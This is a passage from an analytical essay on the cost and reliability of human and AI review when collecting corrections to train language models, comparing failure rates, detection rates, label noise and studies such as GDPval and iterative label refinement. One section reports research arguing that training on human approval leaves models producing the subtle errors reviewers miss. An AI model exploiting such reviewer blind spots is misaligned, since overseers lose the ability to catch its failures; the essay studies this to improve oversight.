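| 50% | 2.5 | 15 | 1 |

An experiment that allows each method 1,000 labels treats a correction at a 2% failure rate and one at 50% as equal, though the first takes nine times as long. A team with a fixed budget has to compare improvement per minute. If a correction improves the model by V, and a demonstration improves it by U and takes t minutes to write, correcting failures is the better use of time when

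V / (r/(fd) + c) > U / t

In the example, at a 2% failure rate, a correction has to be worth more than nine demonstrations to justify the time it takes. If a correction is worth two demonstrations, correcting is the better use of time when the model fails more than 12.5% of the time. If a correction is worth only one demonstration, the failure rate has to be above 50%, and correcting is never the better use of time if a demonstration takes ten minutes or less to write.

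The failure rate also affects what a reviewer should do after finding a failure. At a 2% failure rate, finding one takes 125 minutes and correcting it adds only 8% to that, so a reviewer who records only a verdict loses most of the value of the search. At 50%, finding one takes 5 minutes and correcting it triples the total time. At the 2% rate, the reviewer also produces about 61 verdicts of "right" for every failure caught, but these carry little information.

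### Measured times and pay

Two minutes is a realistic time for reviewing a short output. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), online workers checked the facts in single sentences written by Gemini. They completed 25.2 ratings an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes, and got 75.1% of them right.

Longer outputs take longer to review. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* spent an average of 419 seconds choosing between two long answers. When they also marked the good and bad passages in both answers and gave reasons, the average rose only to 455 seconds, because they had to read everything closely either way. *Memento No More* (2025) puts the time to read an AI agent's failed attempt and identify the mistake at 5 minutes for someone who already knows the kind of task.

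Professional work takes even longer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, estimates that an expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. At median wages, doing the task costs $361 and reviewing the attempt costs $86. If a model failed on 2% of such tasks and reviewers noticed 80% of the failures, finding one failure would cost about $5,400, or 15 times as much as having an expert do a task.

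Median wages may understate the cost of corrections. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys. At that rate, the 135-minute correction in the table would cost $900 and the 15-minute one $100. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each.

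Simple labels are much cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, workers earning £9 an hour labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or about 8 cents each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. When a label costs 8 cents, an elaborate scheme for choosing which outputs to label can't save much money.

### Weak models: failures are easy to find and hard to use

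The formula makes a weak model look like the best one to correct, because it assumes that c stays the same. In practice, a very poor output can take as long to repair as to replace. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate what happens when an expert reviews a model's attempt and does the whole task again if the attempt isn't good enough. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to a human expert's 12.5% of the time, so the expected time is

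109 + 0.875 × 404 ≈ 463 minutes

compared with 404 for an expert who ignores the model. For GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, the figure is about 360 minutes, including the few minutes the model needs. Reviewing first saves time only if the model wins more than about 27% of the time, which is the ratio of 109 to 404.

These figures are about getting work done, and it is harsh to assume that the expert redoes everything. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losses, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". An expert could probably have repaired many of the other outputs in much less than 404 minutes.

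But when an output needs replacing, the expert spends 404 minutes writing a good answer whether or not they read the bad one first. Reviewing the bad one takes another 109 minutes and confirms that it was worse, which was already likely. A team could instead pair the expert's answer with GPT-4o's unread attempt, label the expert's as better, and be wrong only about one time in eight. With a model this weak, a team collecting training data is usually better off paying for demonstrations and skipping the review.

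### Strong models: most flagged failures can be false alarms

Reviewers also mark good outputs as bad. Suppose they flag 5% of good outputs and 80% of bad ones. If the model fails 2% of the time, then out of 1,000 outputs they flag 16 bad ones and 49 good ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged outputs are bad. If the model fails 20% of the time, 80% of the flagged outputs are bad.

This is a serious problem for targeted labelling. The reviewers make 53 mistakes across all 1,000 outputs (49 false alarms and 4 missed failures), so a model trained on the whole set learns from labels that are about 5% wrong. If a team keeps only the flagged outputs, about 75% of the same reviewers' labels are wrong.

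A second review makes the flags much more accurate and adds little time, because few outputs need one. If another equally accurate person rereads the 65 flagged outputs and the team keeps only those that both reject, about 84% of the remaining outputs will be real failures. Including time spent "correcting" right answers, each real correction takes about 178 minutes, up from 166. These estimates assume that the two reviewers make mistakes independently.

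Expert reviewers disagree often enough to make some failures doubtful. In GDPval, two experts comparing the same pieces of work agreed 71% of the time. When new experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they preferred the model's version in 23% of their ratings. That share is sizeable even though GPT-5 failed to win 61% of the time, and it would probably be larger for a model that rarely lost.

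The detection rate may also fall as a model improves, because reviewers look less hard for mistakes they don't expect. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this by assuming that the chance of missing an error shrinks exponentially as checking time grows. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to fix, and missing it wastes 600 minutes. Checking then saves time only if the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. A reviewer who minimises total time would check for about 16 minutes at an error rate of 20%, catching 96% of errors, but for only about 4 minutes at an error rate of 2%, catching 58%. Treating the detection rate d as a constant 0.8 therefore overstates how well review works for strong models.

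Reviewers who trust the model too much do worse than this. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When told that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment is not direct evidence about human reviewers. Teams can measure their own reviewers' detection rate by adding known errors to the queue, which also gives the reviewers a reason to keep looking.

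### Training on unreliable labels

The harm a wrong label does depends on the training method. According to the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), reinforcement learning with a noisy check still moves the model toward right answers as long as the check accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and the noise mainly slows learning. The reviewers in the example accept 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so they easily meet this condition.

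Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much label noise a model can tolerate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of answers corrupted, most models did nearly as well as with clean ones. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science but deteriorated at 50% on graph problems. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found a large gap between clean and noisy training, and five algorithms meant to improve on GRPO did not narrow it. On a hard mathematics competition, the models trained on noisy data began to collapse after 400 steps, while the model trained on clean data kept improving. Few teams could count on their model tolerating the flagged set above, where 75% of the labels are wrong.

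In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (2025), Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt compared how unreliable labels affect imitation and preference training. In most experiments, a small model stood in for an error-prone person, writing demonstrations for a larger model and then judging pairs of the larger model's answers. The tasks were solving school mathematics problems, writing database queries and responding to requests, some of which were unsafe.

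The larger models did better than the flawed demonstrations they had learned from, but well short of what they achieved with correct ones. Further training with DPO on the small model's verdicts helped little or not at all, and sometimes did harm. Ye and colleagues trace this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weak penalty lets the larger model learn the mistakes in the verdicts, while a strong one prevents the large changes needed to unlearn the errors in the demonstrations.

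Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses verdicts to repair the training data:

1. The team splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a model on each.
2. Each model answers the prompts in the half it hasn't seen.
3. An annotator compares each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Where the annotator prefers the new answer, it replaces the old one, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round.
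5. The team trains a new model from scratch on the updated dataset and repeats the process.

This method beat DPO in all four simulated settings. Replacing demonstrations without asking the annotator made the models worse, so even unreliable verdicts helped when used this way. The method reverses the usual roles by using the model's answers to correct people's failures. In one case, a worker with a minute or two to explain "random forest", a machine learning technique, described a kind of woodland. Another worker chose the model's explanation instead.

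Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with human workers, who had 1–2 minutes per demonstration and 30–60 seconds per comparison. Label refinement again did better, but DPO improved the model before levelling off. The researchers suspect that these answers were still fairly easy to compare in a hurry. The finding that preference training adds nothing therefore comes from simulated judges, and it covers only DPO, not RLHF with a separate reward model.

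In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues give the best evidence that a model can learn from weak outputs. They trained Llama models on pairs of answers from weaker models. The eight-billion-parameter Llama's average score on eight tests fell from 63.9 to 56.1 when it imitated the better answer in each pair, but rose from 63.9 to 64.5 when it learned by DPO to prefer the better answer to the worse one. In a larger test, they paired answers from a three-billion-parameter model with answers from a model half that size. Training on these pairs was enough for an eight-billion-parameter model to match Tülu 3, a leading open model built with help from GPT-4o.

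Preference training can therefore get more out of poor answers than imitation can, the opposite of what Ye and colleagues found. The results probably differ because Geng and colleagues used weak answers but could usually predict which was better, since one model was larger than the other, while the verdicts in Ye and colleagues' study were often wrong. DPO should work for a team with poor outputs and trustworthy comparisons, but a team with unreliable reviewers has more reason to use their verdicts to clean up demonstrations. Cleaning also has limits. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove that under common assumptions label refinement leaves some error that no amount of data removes, and that an ideal method would do better, though it is impractical to compute.

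### Errors that collect where reviewers don't look

Random mistakes by reviewers slow training down, but consistent ones can misdirect it, because the model learns to produce whatever reviewers wrongly approve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do safety research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the ones that remain are those they are least likely to catch.

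Training on corrections could make the remaining failures take longer to find. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time. Half its failures are obvious, and reviewers catch 95% of them. The other half are subtle, and reviewers catch 30%. At 2 minutes per output, finding a failure takes 16 minutes on average. Now suppose training removes each kind of failure in proportion to how often reviewers catch it. The failure rate drops to 7.5%, but nearly all the remaining failures are subtle, so the overall detection rate falls from 62.5% to 34%. Finding a failure now takes 78 minutes on average, compared with 43 if the detection rate had stayed the same.

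Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems make mistakes unlike those people make, which reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may hurry. The researchers argue mostly from reasoning and don't measure how detection rates change during training. They accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch and that in most fields later work exposes mistakes reviewers missed. They worry most about tasks without clear standards, where even experts judge badly and a mistake could do serious damage before anyone finds it.

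Finding a fault can be much easier than avoiding one. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own code. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed, using a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and authors altered the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people.

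That is good evidence that review can keep up when code can be run and tested. It doesn't settle the argument about hidden errors, because the known bugs were only those that people had found. The reviewer's results also worsened faster on AI-written code than on human-written code as it was given less computing power, as one would expect if the AI-written bugs were harder to see.

### Letting a program find the failures

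For a strong model, the reading term, r/(fd), makes up most of the time per correction, so reviewers save the most time by reading fewer good outputs. If a program can compare each answer with a known one, reviewers see only failures. At a 2% failure rate, this cuts the time per correction from 135 minutes to 12.5. OpenAI used such a check to select convincing wrong answers in mathematics.

An imperfect check can still be useful. Suppose it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of right answers, like the human reviewers above. About a quarter of the outputs it flags for review are failures, and a correction takes about 20 minutes. But the failures it misses never reach a person, so the team catches only 64% of failures, compared with 80% if reviewers read everything. If the check always misses a certain kind of failure, training will never correct it.

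When weak outputs are detected automatically, the amount of review also falls as the model improves. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI annotator examined only the failed attempts at a set of simulated household tasks, and the number of annotations per training step fell from about 116 to 14 over the run.

*Memento No More* makes each human correction cover more failures by having an expert write one hint for each type of mistake. After reading a failed attempt, the expert writes instructions that help a model find similar steps elsewhere, then writes the hint and checks a sample of the results. The process takes about 19 minutes per hint, or 7.6 hours for the 24 hints written for a set of office tasks. The method suits mistakes that recur in a recognisable form.

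### AI reviewers and their false alarms

When there is no answer key, a model can suggest which outputs people should check. *ACT as Human* (2025) estimates that human labelling of 50,000 small photographs would cost $4,000. Having GPT-4o label them and criticise its own labels, with people correcting the most doubtful 10%, would cost $600. Using a second model on rented hardware as the critic would raise that to $2,500, so the cost of running a critic can cancel much of the saving.

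Jain and colleagues also measured accuracy. Their AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, more than the 80.6% that a majority vote of human raters got right. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using people for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters also saw the web pages and quotations the AI had found, accuracy rose to 91.3%. At about 5.5 ratings per sentence, people would need roughly 420 hours to check every sentence, but about 100 hours to check only the 280 doubtful ones, even at the slower pace of raters who read the evidence.

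This method can't catch the fact-checker's confident mistakes. Based on these figures, the fact-checker made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences that no person would see. Microsoft's RLTHF, which used human labels for only 6–7% of its data, similarly misses errors that its reward model shares.

Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they see. Jain and colleagues found that raters shown the AI's verdict with either its reasoning or its confidence did worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI had got wrong. Showing only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. With practice, unaided raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By that later round, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing verdicts with confidence scores made raters less accurate.

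AI assistance can also shorten reading. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the legal requirements for a ruling against someone who hadn't responded. An AI assistant that cited passages in the documents improved their accuracy by 6% and cut their time by over 25%. In the running example, a 25% cut in reading time lowers the time per correction at a 2% failure rate from 135 minutes to about 104, which is useful but much less than a filter saves.

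AI reviewers also raise false alarms. The one in *To Err Is Human* (2025) flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 research papers, and people confirmed 263 of them (83%). In a separate test, it found 60% of the mistakes that the researchers had planted. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), where one model reviews another's work, 9.4% of the false alarms seemed to come from gaps in the reviewing model's knowledge, usually a claim that some real tool or feature didn't exist. The reviewing model's severity ratings did little to separate correct findings from false alarms. It rated 70% of its correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of its false alarms. If half of all findings were correct, keeping only those rated major or critical would raise that share to just 56%.

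Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether a finding is worth showing to someone:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug caught early saves 60 minutes, checking a finding takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A finding is then worth showing if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. For the code reviewer, OpenAI accepted some missed bugs to get fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that is often wrong. For checks used only in training, it preferred too many alarms to too few. A team collecting human corrections is closer to the first case, since a person has to read every alarm.

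### Stopping at the first error

Reviewers can also stop reading once they find a mistake, as OpenAI's annotators did with mathematical solutions. If a solution takes 2 minutes to read and has ten steps, and the first error is equally likely to be at any of them, stopping there saves 0.9 minutes on average. But this saves time only on the failures a reviewer catches. At a 50% failure rate, it reduces the reading time per caught failure from 5 minutes to 4.1, and at a 2% failure rate, from 125 minutes to 124.1.

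Reviewers can save more time by correcting only the first mistake, but the model learns less. In the study of feedback on passages, models were scored on a chess-style rating based on human judgments. Those trained on ordinary choices between two answers scored 1,465, those trained on answers with only the first disliked passage rewritten scored 1,525, and those trained on fully revised answers scored 1,612. The margins of error are wide, but an automatic judge ranked the three in the same order. The annotators had marked an average of 4.7 faults per answer before the rewriting began, so the study doesn't show how much time they would have saved by stopping at one. The saving would hardly matter for a strong model, because a reviewer who has spent two hours finding a rare failure may as well correct all of it.
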